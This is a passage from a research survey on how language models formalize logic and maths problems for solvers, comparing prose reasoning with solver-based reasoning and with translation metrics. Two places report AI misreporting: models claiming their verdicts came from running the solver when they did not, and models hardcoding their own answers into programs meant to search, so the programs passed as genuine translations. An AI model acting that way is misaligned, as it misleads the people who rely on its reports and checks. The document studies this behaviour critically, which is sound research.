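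They examined by hand 40 problems, apparently from each dataset, that the solver got right and the prose reasoning got wrong. On GSM-SYS, 29 of the errors (72.5 percent) were planning errors and 11 (27.5 percent) were execution errors. In a typical planning error from GSM, three people's ages add up to 100, Paul is 10 years older than John, and Peter is as old as Paul and John together. The model wrote correct equations but left out one John when it added them up. It got 3 × John + 20 = 100 instead of 4 × John + 20 = 100, and concluded that Peter was 63.33 years old instead of 50. In an execution error, the model planned correctly but calculated 22 × 4 − 3 as 87 instead of 85.

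Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the errors are in planning. That holds for GSM-SYS, but the planning share was 42.5 percent on GSM and 47.5 percent on CLUTRR, with too few cases to tell which kind of error was more common on those two datasets. Because they chose only problems that the solver had got right, their classification separates kinds of inference error and cannot be used to estimate how common translation errors are.

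### Mistranslations that a solver can detect

A word problem, like the law school questions, should have exactly one answer, so some translation errors can be detected without a reference formula. SatLM classes constraints as unsatisfiable if they have no solution and as ambiguous if they allow several answers.

In one problem, a rectangle is 42 inches wide and has an area of 1,638 square inches, and the question is how many such rectangles would reach a length of 390 inches. The model set the rectangle's length to 390 and also to the area divided by the width, which is 39. These values contradict each other, so the constraints were unsatisfiable. In another problem, three numbers add up to 500. The model defined the total as the sum of the three but omitted the constraint that it equals 500, so many answers were possible.

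Other mistakes produce equations with exactly one solution, which is wrong, so the solver reports no error. In one problem, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big bell, and rings both 52 times altogether. In the dataset, the phrase means a third of the big bell's rings plus four, so the big bell rings 36 times. The model multiplied by four instead of adding it, and the only solution to its equations is about 22.3 rings for the big bell.

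SatLM can decline to answer when the solver returns an unsatisfiable or ambiguous result. Ye and colleagues measure the benefit with selective accuracy, the share of right answers among the problems the system answered. On GSM-SYS, selective accuracy was 77.1 percent for SatLM and 45.2 percent for program-aided prompting, where an interpreter can detect only errors that crash the code.

Most of this difference has little to do with declining to answer. Overall accuracy already differed by 26 points, 69.4 against 43.3 percent. Had unsatisfiable and ambiguous results counted as wrong answers, SatLM's 77.1 percent would have been 71.3 percent, so the two signals are worth about six points. How many mistakes they catch depends heavily on the dataset:

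| SatLM's results | GSM-SYS | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable or ambiguous | 7.4% | 4.9% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answer returned | 20.6% | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| Share of these failures that the signals caught | 26% | 19% | 73% |

The signals caught nearly three-quarters of the failures on CLUTRR but only a fifth to a quarter on the mathematics problems. A likely reason is that CLUTRR's family stories contain more facts than are needed to find the answer, so a misread relationship tends to contradict the others. A word problem usually gives just enough equations to determine the answer, so a wrong equation leads to a wrong answer without causing a contradiction.

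The signals can also appear when the model has made no mistake. One CLUTRR story mentions Paul's brother Kirk and then says, "Paul and his son Michael went to look at cars". "His" is meant to refer to Kirk, but it can also be read as referring to Paul. Ye and colleagues note that ambiguous results on this dataset usually come from ambiguous stories.

A solver's score measures translation accuracy only roughly, because many mistranslations go undetected. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report solver scores as translation accuracy in *From Hypothesis to Premises*. They took the translator from SymbCoT, a system in which the model reasons over its own formulas, and passed the formulas to solvers. With GPT-4, the scores were 73.8 percent on FOLIO, 83.4 percent on ProofWriter and 43.0 percent on AR-LSAT. Wrong formulas that happen to give the right answer inflate such scores, and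 wrong benchmark labels can raise or lower them. Li and colleagues follow Logic-LM's set-up, and their AR-LSAT score matches the 43.0 percent that Logic-LM reached with its chain-of-thought fallback. If they kept the fallback, many of the correct answers on AR-LSAT may have come from the model's prose reasoning rather than the solver.

### Giving models the correct formulas

The bottom left cell of the grid, where the model reasons from correct formulas, is the most direct test of inference. *LogicSkills* is a recent benchmark that includes such a test. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, used a program to generate each sentence together with its formula, so nobody had to translate anything by hand, and Z3 checked the resulting arguments. The benchmark scores three skills separately:

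- Translation: the model gets one sentence and a list of permitted symbols, and writes a formula. Any logically equivalent formula counts as correct.
- Judging validity: the model reads three to five premises in English and picks out which of six conclusions must follow.
- Building a countermodel: the model gets the formulas of an invalid argument and describes a structure of three objects in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The two structures for Ana and Ben did the same job for "Ben is trained".

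Only the countermodel task tests inference from given formulas. These are the results for a few of the ten models, using the English versions of the other two tasks:

| Model | Judging validity | Translation | Countermodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 85% | 89% |
| o3 | 99% | 94% | 99% |

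Building a structure that satisfies several formulas at once is much harder than picking a label, so GPT-4o's 10 percent doesn't mean that it draws wrong conclusions nine times out of ten. Still, this is a failure of inference that misreading cannot explain. Almost three-quarters of the failed attempts across all models were well-formed structures that didn't meet the requirements, typically because one of the premises was false in them. The two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-32B and o3, are far better at the task, and o3 has almost no weakness in any of the three skills.

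*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write whole proofs. The problems are in formal notation with no real-world content, and a program checks each step of a proof and finds the first serious mistake. On a basic proof-writing task in propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers, GPT-4.1 scored 35 percent, DeepSeek 3.1 49 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94 percent. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22 percent and o4-mini 6 percent.

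They also found that models often write a proof containing a bad step and then reject the same step when shown it alone. Such a model can recognize the mistake but does not reliably avoid it during a long derivation. An inference error in a long problem is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the rule it broke.

Strong models make few errors on simpler inferences. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments, half of them with invented words, as in "All blargs are zimons". Six models scored above 95 percent. The arguments are in English, so a model could still misread them, but sentences this simple make that unlikely. Twelve of the 14 models did better when the logically correct verdict agreed with common belief. Abstract formulas remove this source of inference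 errors, but small models can struggle even with formulas. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a small model that had to pick the relevant premises out of already formalized arguments did significantly worse than a symbolic method.

### When the model beats the solver

If the formulas are wrong, comparing the model with the solver can give strange results. *Know Your Limits* had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements and then judge, from their own formulas, whether a statement followed. Z3 judged the same formulas. A solver makes no logical slips, so one might expect it to win, but all five models beat it:

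| Model | Model judges | Z3 judges | Z3, runnable formulas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 59.0% |

The scoring explains part of the gap. Z3 was marked wrong when formulas failed to run or contradicted each other, while the model could still judge them. The last column excludes these cases, which closes most of the gap for GPT-OSS and all of it for Llama, although Z3's score then covers fewer problems. The scoring doesn't explain Claude's 8.5-point lead, since all of Claude's formulas ran.

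The rest comes largely from assumptions missing from the formulas. When a formula lacks a needed link, Z3 returns "neutral", and the model fills the gap from its general knowledge or from the contract. Sometimes this produces the right label, but it isn't inference from the formulas, even though the models presented their verdicts as the outcome of running the solver. The models gave definite verdicts that Z3 did not support in 15.3 percent (GPT-OSS) to 52.5 percent (Qwen) of cases. Qwen's figure drops to 28.6 percent without the invalid translations. The opposite error, failing to recognize something the formulas do entail, was much rarer, at 0.7 to 4.4 percent.

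When the model writes its own formulas, its inference is therefore better measured by how often its verdict agrees with the solver's on those formulas than by accuracy. If the formulas are correct, the two measures coincide, because the solver's verdict is the right answer.

### Does the written translation show how the model read the text?

Using formulas to diagnose errors in prose reasoning also requires assuming that the formulas a model writes on request reflect the reading it uses when it answers in prose. The results of Rabern and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption. GPT-4o translated 72 percent of single sentences correctly. If its errors were independent and all sentences equally hard, it would translate all the premises of a four-premise argument correctly about 27 percent of the time. Yet it solved 85 percent of the validity problems, far more than expected if its prose answers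 relied on the same readings as its formulas.

The comparison is rough because the translation prompt demanded a bare formula, while the validity prompt allowed any amount of working. Also, about half of the failed translations across all models were malformed rather than wrong in meaning, and a wrong formula can still lead to the right answer. A training experiment still supports the same conclusion. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 100,000 translation examples. Its translation score rose from 8.3 to 95.0 percent, but its score on judging validity rose only from 36.7 to 39.7 percent. If the model had been judging arguments by translating them this way, its validity score should have risen more.

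A model that writes a wrong formula for a sentence might still understand that sentence in an ordinary conversation.

### Reasoning that happens during translation

The grid also leaves out inference that happens during translation. One of SatLM's worked examples, for a dataset of board-game puzzles, includes the fact that a gecko has 13 friends and a rule about geckos with more than 8. The researchers' translation reads "has_more_than_8_friends(gecko) = True". Whoever wrote it had already worked out that 13 is more than 8, so the solver never receives the number 13. If a model got this step wrong, the test would record its inference error as a translation error.

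Ye and colleagues give other examples, in which the model has to interpret "animals" as the chickens and cows together, or treat red as a primary color. The age puzzle above contains another. The third person is named Jean at first and John later, and the model treated the two names as one person in its equations without comment. A strict translation would have treated them as two people, leaving the puzzle without a definite answer.

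Reasoning models, which write a long working-out (a trace) before they answer, take this much further. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3.8-27B had to turn a scheduling, logic-grid or block-stacking problem into a program. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85 percent of the traces contained attempts to solve the problem, and 77 percent stated a complete answer. These attempts took up 24 percent of all the reasoning text.

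Usually the program then searched for the answer from scratch, without using this work. But 9 percent of the programs that ran copied some or all of the answer from the trace. In 47 of them, the model had written its own answer into the code, so running the program tested only the model's prose reasoning. Nineteen of these hardcoded programs came from traces with a wrong answer, and all 19 gave wrong answers. A researcher following the grid would have called them translation errors. When the trace's answer was right, the hardcoded programs passed as successful translations.

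Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues removed 97 percent of it, without lowering accuracy, by replacing the problem's values with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This method suits scheduling problems, where the same program can handle many sets of times. It is less clear how to apply it to texts such as FOLIO problems, where the facts are part of what the model has to translate.

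### Differences in prompt and format

Changing whether the model or a solver does the inference usually changes the prompt too, and a prompt change alone can shift scores by as much as the effect being studied. When Ye and colleagues replaced one of the eight worked examples in their chain-of-thought prompt while preparing their experiment, accuracy on GSM-SYS rose from 35.7 to 46.5 percent. That increase is larger than the 8 points the model gained from writing constraints before reasoning in prose, so the gain from constraints alone is not well established.

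*Know Your Limits* compared how five models did with a simple prompt and with the long prompt for formal reasoning, modified to ask for a label straight away. With no solver involved, all five did worse with the long prompt, by between 3.6 points (Qwen) and 15.9 points (Llama).

A model's score also depends on the language it answers in. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared answers in prose, Python, Z3 code and constraint code on 66 sets of tasks. Most models did best in prose, and Jiang and colleagues name the share of programs that ran as a key reason for the differences. So a model that does better in prose than with a solver may be a good reasoner, or it may just write poor Z3 code.

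### Which conclusions survive

Failures on correct formulas supplied to the model are the safest evidence of inference errors. The model had no natural-language text to misread, and a solver can confirm that the problem had an answer. The model may still have failed because it handles the notation poorly.

A wrong answer from a solver is good evidence of a bad translation if the control gives the right answer and the program actually searches for its result. Anyone testing a reasoning model now has to check that the program does search.

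SatLM's main finding still holds in a weaker form. Its sample outputs show code-davinci-002 writing correct equations and then failing to solve them, and a gap of 14.9 points is hard to explain without many such cases. But the size of the gap depends on prompts and formulas that may have differed. The gap was also measured on one model from 2022, and the *LogicSkills* results for o3 show how much can change with a different model.

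These comparisons can't establish what percentage of a model's prose errors come from misreading and what percentage from bad inference, because they don't show how the model read the problem when it wrote the prose. The data of Amonkar and colleagues come closest, since each case contains a prose trace with an answer and a program, both written by the same model in one go. In 84 cases the trace reached a wrong answer and the program searched for the answer independently. In 37 of them the program gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the model misread the problem and carried the misreading into both, unless the program copied from the trace in a way that the checks missed. In about 27 the program was right, so the model had represented the problem correctly and made a mistake while solving it in prose. The other 20 or so programs were wrong in a different way from the trace, and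 their errors could have come from either misreading or inference.

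## Do models fail on different problems when a solver does the inference?

If prose reasoning and solver-based reasoning break down for separate reasons, they should also go wrong on separate problems. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, checked whether they do. Their system, short for "Logical Inference via Neurosymbolic Computation", pairs first-order logic with Prover9, as Logic-LM did for FOLIO. They tested three models of the time: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and StarCoder+, a smaller open model trained mostly on program code. Each model worked under four conditions:

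- Naive: the model gives the label straight away.
- Scratchpad: the model writes formulas and then gives the label itself.
- Chain of thought: the model reasons in prose and then gives the label.
- Solver: the model writes formulas and Prover9 gives the label.

Every prompt used the same eight FOLIO problems as worked examples. Each model answered every question ten times, and the most frequent label became its final answer. Translations that didn't run were left out of the count.

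The test problems came from FOLIO and the open-world version of ProofWriter. Olausson and colleagues removed 22 faulty items from FOLIO's 204 validation problems, leaving 182. They drew 360 problems from ProofWriter, 20 for each label at each proof depth from 0 to 5. The ProofWriter problems average 18.8 premises and the FOLIO problems 5.3, so the models had to handle far longer texts on ProofWriter than they had seen in the worked examples.

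### Scores, proof depth and voting

The figures marked "about" follow from differences that Olausson and colleagues report between methods.

| Model | FOLIO, solver | FOLIO, best without solver | ProofWriter, solver | ProofWriter, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 56.0% | 41.8% | about 82% | near chance (33%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 54.9% | 96.4% | about 44% |
| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 75.3% | 98.3% | about 72% |

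On ProofWriter, the solver helped every model a lot, and StarCoder+ with the solver scored higher than GPT-4 with chain of thought. On FOLIO, the solver helped the two weaker models. GPT-4 did slightly worse with it than when reasoning in prose, but the difference is only five problems and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

Proof depth explains much of the difference on ProofWriter. Without a solver, GPT-3.5 did better than chance when the conclusion followed immediately from the premises. With chain of thought, it could also do some one-step proofs, but on longer ones it did no better than chance. GPT-4 stayed above chance at every depth but got worse as proofs grew longer. With the solver, both models were close to perfect at all depths. StarCoder+ still got somewhat worse on longer proofs with the solver, which Olausson and colleagues take as a sign that it translates larger problems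 less well. Another possible reason is that a longer proof depends on more formulas, so it is more likely to include a wrong one and fail.

Voting raised the solver's scores on FOLIO considerably. GPT-4's formulas failed to run in 13 percent of attempts, GPT-3.5's in 24 percent and StarCoder+'s in 38 percent. In *LOGICPO*, Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025) scored the same GPT-4 translations one attempt at a time. They found that 64.0 percent gave the right label, 23.1 percent gave a wrong one and 12.9 percent didn't run. Among those that ran, 73.5 percent were right, which is about the same as the score with voting. So for GPT-4, voting mostly made up for translations that failed to run. Chain of thought gained nothing from voting, so with one attempt per problem, GPT-4 would have scored roughly 11 points lower with the solver than with chain of thought.

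### Formulas without a solver

Writing formulas did not help the models when they had to supply the label themselves (the scratchpad condition). On FOLIO, StarCoder+ with a scratchpad did no better than a program that always answers "Uncertain". On ProofWriter, whose sentences are short and easy to translate, scratchpad scores were no better than naive ones.

The models may still have been able to reason from formulas. The worked examples put the label directly after the last formula, so a model following them had no room to write out any steps. In the SatLM experiments, too, models gained little from writing constraints when they had to answer immediately afterward.

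Newer models sometimes do benefit from writing formulas. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) reran the four conditions with five open models on 81 FOLIO problems and on altered versions that swap key nouns for implausible ones but keep the logic. On the originals, the scratchpad and naive scores were within three points of each other. On the altered versions, the scratchpad scored higher with every model, and with Llama 3.1 8B it scored 73 percent, compared with 48 percent for naive. Perhaps writing formulas makes the model rely less on what the words suggest.

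### How translations fail and how prose fails

Olausson and colleagues then examined GPT-4's mistakes on FOLIO, where its solver and chain-of-thought scores were close. They describe three main ways the translations failed.

Some formulas omit a fact that the text leaves unstated. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read the book "Walden". GPT-4 wrote Reads(harry, walden) but not Person(harry), so the rule about people never applied to Harry. GPT-4 also left out Book(walden), which the text does state, so adding Person(harry) alone would not have fixed the answer.

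Other formulas lose stated information through the choice of predicates. GPT-4 translated a sentence about a Nazi German politician as NaziGermanPolitician(heinrichSchmidt). The conclusion to be tested was that Schmidt was German, written German(heinrichSchmidt). Prover9 treats these as unrelated predicates, so it returned Uncertain instead of True.

The third kind of failure is a syntax error, usually from using the same symbol with different numbers of arguments. In a problem about the seasons, *Summer* was a predicate in one formula, Summer(x), and a name in another, Loves(x, Summer), which Prover9 does not allow.

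Formulas that simply misstate a sentence were rare. Olausson and colleagues found very few from GPT-4. Vishwanadha and colleagues later sorted GPT-3.5's failures on FOLIO into the same categories and counted 36 cases of bad syntax, 22 of unstated facts, 13 of lost information and only one plainly wrong translation.

When GPT-4 reasoned in prose, it made other kinds of errors, and sometimes its answer contradicted its reasoning. One problem gave only the premises that platypuses are toothless mammals and some facts about teeth. Asked whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 wrote that nothing in the premises suggested they were, then answered False, although its reasoning supported Uncertain. The error may come from confusing "not provable" with "false" rather than from a bad deduction.

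In other cases the deduction itself was invalid. In one problem, the premises were that international students with an F1 visa who want to work in the United States must apply for one of two work permits, CPT or OPT, and that Mike, an international student, needs to apply for CPT. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, but the rule does not exclude the possibility that students without an F1 visa also need CPT.

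GPT-4 also missed proofs that take several steps. In one problem, it had to decide whether a Greyhound is a Boeing 707. The proof starts by assuming that it is. It is then a plane, and all planes in this problem are empty, so it can't carry several passengers. All airlines can, so Greyhound is not an airline, and by another premise there are then no Greyhound planes. That contradicts the starting assumption, so the correct label is False. None of GPT-4's ten attempts started from this assumption, and the two that Olausson and colleagues print both end in Uncertain.

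They don't report how common each kind of prose failure was, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, automatically classified the errors in wrong prose answers to FOLIO problems. Nearly 66 percent were a rule read backwards, as in Mike's case, or a failure to consider every branch of a statement such as "either … or".

### Why lost information leads to "Uncertain"

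In first-order logic, whatever follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them, so removing a premise can remove conclusions but can't add any. This is why dropping a premise in the nurse example turned True into Uncertain. Dropping a premise can't turn True into False, or Uncertain into True.

The guarantee applies only to losses that weaken the premises. Leaving a condition out of a rule makes the rule stronger. If "all trained nurses are paid" becomes "all nurses are paid", the solver may prove things that the text doesn't support. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely made errors like this, which add information absent from the text.

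Errors in prose reasoning show no such tendency toward one answer. Reading the visa rule backward led to True when the correct answer was Uncertain, and missing the proof about the Greyhound led to Uncertain when the correct answer was False.

Precision and recall on definite answers make the difference visible. Precision is the share of a method's True and False answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the problems labeled True or False that the method gets right. The solver route had 93 percent precision and 60 percent recall, and chain of thought had 81 and 75 percent. Together with the overall scores and the share of each label, these percentages give approximate counts:

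| GPT-4 on 182 FOLIO problems | Solver | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| True or False, correct | 69 | 87 |
| True or False, wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Uncertain, correct | 63 | 50 |
| Uncertain, wrong | 41 | 25 |
| No translation ran | 4 | – |

In about four out of five of its mistakes, the solver answered "Uncertain" when the correct answer was True or False. A True or False from the solver was therefore much more trustworthy than one from GPT-4's prose reasoning. The solver's "Uncertain" answers were right only about 60 percent of the time, because it could give that answer either when the text left the question open or when the translation had lost something.

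### How far the mistakes overlap

At least one method gave a wrong answer on 74 of the 182 problems. Only the solver method was wrong on 29 of them, only chain of thought on 24, and both on 21. Olausson and colleagues inspected the 21 shared failures and judged 16 to be ambiguous or misstated, which leaves five sound problems that both methods got wrong.

Even on those five problems, the two methods failed for different reasons. Chain of thought never found the proof. The translations for three of the problems had errors. One used separate symbols for "does not live at home" and for the negation of "lives at home", one left out the unstated fact that Rose and Jerry are human, and one misstated the conclusion. For the other two problems, none of the ten translations ran.

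Olausson and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other and fail under distinct circumstances, but their counts suggest at most that the failures are unrelated. Chain of thought failed on 45 of the 182 problems and the solver on 50, so if the failures were unrelated, both methods would fail on about 12 problems (45 × 50 / 182). Both failed on 21, more than chance predicts. Without the 16 faulty problems, chance predicts about six shared failures and the actual number is five. But this correction favors the researchers' conclusion, because they looked for faults only among the shared failures, and some of the 53 problems that only one method got wrong may also be faulty. They also count four problems as faulty because a name is only implied to be an animal's, although missing facts of this kind are their first category of translation failure.

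Knowing that GPT-4's prose went wrong on a sound problem tells us little about whether its translation went wrong too. Even unrelated failures would be informative, because if some problems were simply hard, both methods should tend to fail on them.

Olausson and colleagues also measured how similar the mistakes of any two methods were. For methods A and B,

similarity = (problems where A and B give the same wrong label) / (problems where A or B is wrong).

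The similarity between two methods is 1 if they make identical mistakes and 0 if they never make the same one. The three conditions without a solver had similarities of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 with one another. The solver condition had similarities of 0.14, 0.21 and 0.22 with those three. If GPT-4's chain of thought and the solver condition failed at the same rates but their failures were unrelated, their similarity would be at most about 0.15.

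GPT-4 starts by writing formulas in both the scratchpad and the solver condition. If bad formulas had caused most of the scratchpad mistakes, those mistakes should have resembled the solver mistakes. They resembled the naive and chain-of-thought mistakes much more closely, which suggests that GPT-4 based its labels on the original text and made little use of the formulas it had just written.

This is good evidence that the two routes fail for largely separate reasons, at least for GPT-4 in 2023. It is weaker evidence that prose answers fail because of bad inference. Olausson and colleagues attribute the chain-of-thought errors to faulty deduction, but some may be misreadings that aren't visible in the prose. The sample is also small, and several FOLIO problems often share one set of premises, so one awkward sentence can cause two or three failures. Olausson and colleagues acknowledge that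 the overlap might differ on longer texts or in another formal language.

### Whether later work finds the same pattern

The closest repetition is *HYBRIDMIND* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which ran GPT-4o on FOLIO's 226 test problems. Chain of thought got 70.4 percent right, LINC got 70.8 percent, and at least one of them was right on 88.1 percent. At least one method failed on 106 problems, and both failed on 27 of them, or 25 percent. That is close to the 28 percent in the 2023 data and again somewhat above chance, which would give about 20 shared failures.

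The solver does not account for all of the 88.1 percent, since any method whose answers vary between attempts does better with two tries. A fair control would be the share of problems that at least one of two chain-of-thought runs gets right. When Han and colleagues had a model choose between prose and solver for each problem, the best result was 76.5 percent, so most of the potential gain was not achieved.

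Their breakdown by problem type fits the idea of separate sources of failure. On problems that annotators wrote from Wikipedia topics, reasoning in prose scored 80 percent and the solver 72 percent. On problems with more complex logic, prose scored 61 percent and the solver 70 percent. The contrast is far larger between tasks that differ more. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, GPT-4o solved 8.9 percent of hard logic-grid puzzles in prose and 62.1 percent by writing constraints for a solver. On EntailmentBank, whose arguments are in ordinary scientific language, it scored 81.8 percent in prose and 27.4 percent with Prolog, because the translations often missed rules that the wording only implied.

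Bansal and colleagues compared labels rather than individual problems. With the small model Qwen2.5 7B, the solver again answered "Uncertain" too often and chain of thought too rarely. When they swapped the nouns in the problems, the solver's scores changed by less than five points with every model, but chain-of-thought scores fell by 26 points with Mistral 7B and 20 with Llama 3.1 8B. Familiar wording evidently helped those two models reason in prose. The solver's scores had started lower, mostly between 60 and 70 percent.

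Methods can fail on different problems even without a solver. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B reason in prose, in code that was not run, and in truth tables that it filled in itself. On 16.7 percent of FOLIO problems and 35.8 percent of ProofWriter problems, only one of the three formats gave the right answer. Some of the difference between LINC and chain of thought may likewise come from the change of format or from chance variation between attempts.

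Current models may no longer give too many definite answers when they reason in prose. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested five recent models on four datasets and asked them for structured proofs. The models often derived correct intermediate facts but stopped too early and answered "Uncertain". Running Prover9 on those cases corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 right ones wrong.

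## How can a translation be judged on its own, apart from the final answer?

Most of the scores reported so far are based on the answer a solver derives from the translation. This measure is coarse because one mistranslated sentence can be enough to fail a problem, and four more in the same problem would not lower the score further.

Longer texts also give a model more chances to make mistakes. Suppose it translates each sentence correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it translates all n premises correctly is then 0.95 to the power n. At the same per-sentence accuracy, this chance is about 76 percent for a FOLIO problem, which has 5.3 premises on average, and about 38 percent for a ProofWriter problem in the LINC experiment, which has 18.8.

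Real scores don't follow this pattern exactly. GPT-4 with a solver got 98.3 percent of those ProofWriter problems right, which would take about 99.9 percent accuracy per sentence if every premise mattered. But a proof usually needs only some of the premises, and a mistake in one of the others often does no harm. Mistakes also aren't independent, because ProofWriter's sentences follow a few templates, and a model that can translate a template once will usually translate it correctly every time.

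Compounding errors may also explain part of a disagreement about how well models translate. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) compares two published estimates for GPT-4, about 52 percent on FOLIO and about 80 percent on MALLS. The FOLIO figure is the share of whole problems whose formulas give the right label, while the MALLS figure is the average similarity between single formulas and their references. A FOLIO problem has about 6.3 sentences, including the conclusion. A model that translated 90 percent of single sentences correctly would get a whole problem right about 51 percent of the time, so the two estimates could reflect similar ability.

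### Choosing the symbols and writing the formula

Brunello and colleagues divide translation into two tasks. In ontology extraction, a model chooses a signature and defines each symbol in it. In logical translation, it writes a formula using symbols that are already defined.

The survey by Brunello and colleagues shows why the choice of symbols deserves separate treatment. It gives three defensible translations of "Every student passed some exam":

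- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

Only the version with grades can represent a later sentence about somebody's mark. A solver will report that any two of these formulas differ, because it treats *Passed*, *PassedSomeExam* and *Grade* as unrelated symbols. Before it can match the formula with *Passed* to the one with *PassedSomeExam*, somebody has to write an extra rule stating that a student has the property *PassedSomeExam* exactly when there is an exam that the student passed.

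Some failures in the LINC experiment came from poorly chosen symbols. Each of GPT-4's formulas about the Nazi German politician was an acceptable translation of its own sentence, but the signature did not connect the formulas.

According to the survey, nobody yet evaluates the quality of a signature directly. Researchers take a correct formula as a sign that its symbols were adequate. Brunello and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model the signature, with the meaning of each symbol, and using logical equivalence with a reference formula as the only measure. This makes scores comparable, but it doesn't test whether the model can choose suitable symbols. In the count of GPT-3.5's failures on FOLIO described earlier, 13 came from information lost through the choice of predicates and only one was a plainly wrong translation. A model could do well with a supplied signature and still fail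 often when it has to invent its own.

### Comparing a translation with a reference formula

The simplest measure, exact match, checks whether two formulas are the same string of symbols after some tidying. It marks A ∧ B as wrong if the reference is B ∧ A.

Other measures give partial credit. Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, apply several of them to the sentence "Holding companies hold several companies". The reference formula is ∀x (HoldingCompany(x) → ∃y (Company(y) ∧ Holds(x, y))), which settles for at least one company. The translation under test is ∀x (HoldingCompany(x) → ∀y (Company(y) → Holds(x, y))), so that every holding company holds every company there is. On a scale from 0 to 1, this bad translation scores as follows:

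| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of symbols | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | Numerical representations of the symbols, taken from a language model | 0.87 |
| Smatch++ | The formulas drawn as graphs | 0.94 |
| LE score | Truth tables | 0.75 |
| Logical equivalence | Truth in every structure | 0 |

BLEU, a metric from machine translation between human languages, scores a formula by how much wording it shares with a reference formula. It can therefore give a high score to a wrong formula that looks like the reference and a low score to a correct formula that is written differently.

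Yang and colleagues introduced the LE score, short for "logical equivalence", with MALLS. It measures something weaker than logical equivalence, because it ignores the quantifiers and treats each predicate as a statement that is either true or false. It then pairs the predicates of the two formulas, lists every combination of truth values, and reports the share on which the formulas agree.

Brunello and colleagues work through an example with the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country":

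- Reference: ∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))
- Translation: ∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

The calculation pairs *InEU* with *CountryInEU* and *EUCountry* with itself, leaving *Country* unpaired. These three predicates have eight combinations of true and false, and the formulas disagree on one of them, where *InEU* is true and the other two are false. In that case the reference is true, because its "if" part is false, but the translation is false. The translation therefore gets an LE score of 7/8, or 0.875, although Brunello and colleagues consider it correct. Its BLEU score is only 0.18 if every symbol counts as a separate token.

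A worse fault is that the LE score stays at 1 if the only change to the reference is from ∀ to ∃, so it cannot distinguish "every" from "some". Suo and Emami confirm this on a larger scale by swapping quantifiers in FOLIO formulas, where the LE score was no better than chance at telling the altered formulas from the originals. In the example about holding companies, the score fell to 0.75 only because the connective had changed too.

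To test whether a translation φ′ is logically equivalent to the reference formula φ, a program gives a solver the formula ¬(φ ↔ φ′), which is true when exactly one of the two is true. If no structure makes it true, φ and φ′ are equivalent. If one does, the solver can return that structure as a counterexample. This test accepts any correct rewording, such as "everything either is not a red cat or is liked by Tom" for "Tom likes every red cat", provided that both formulas use the same symbols.

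The choice of measure changes the results considerably. On FOLIO sentences, translations by the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 0.92 on LE and 0.84 on BLEU, but only 72 percent were equivalent to the reference.

Equivalence has a drawback of its own, which is that a formula with one missing detail gets the same zero as nonsense. Suo and Emami offer a graded alternative based on entailment. For "Every car has a black, round wheel", their program derives five statements that a correct translation must entail, among them "every car has a wheel" and "every car has a black wheel". It also derives statements that are too strong, such as "everything has a black, round wheel", which a correct translation must not entail. A theorem prover checks each one. With P required statements, T of them entailed, and C forbidden statements entailed by mistake,

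score = 2T / (T + P + C).

A translation that omits "black" entails three of the five required statements and none of the three forbidden ones, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. The two required statements it doesn't entail also show what is missing.

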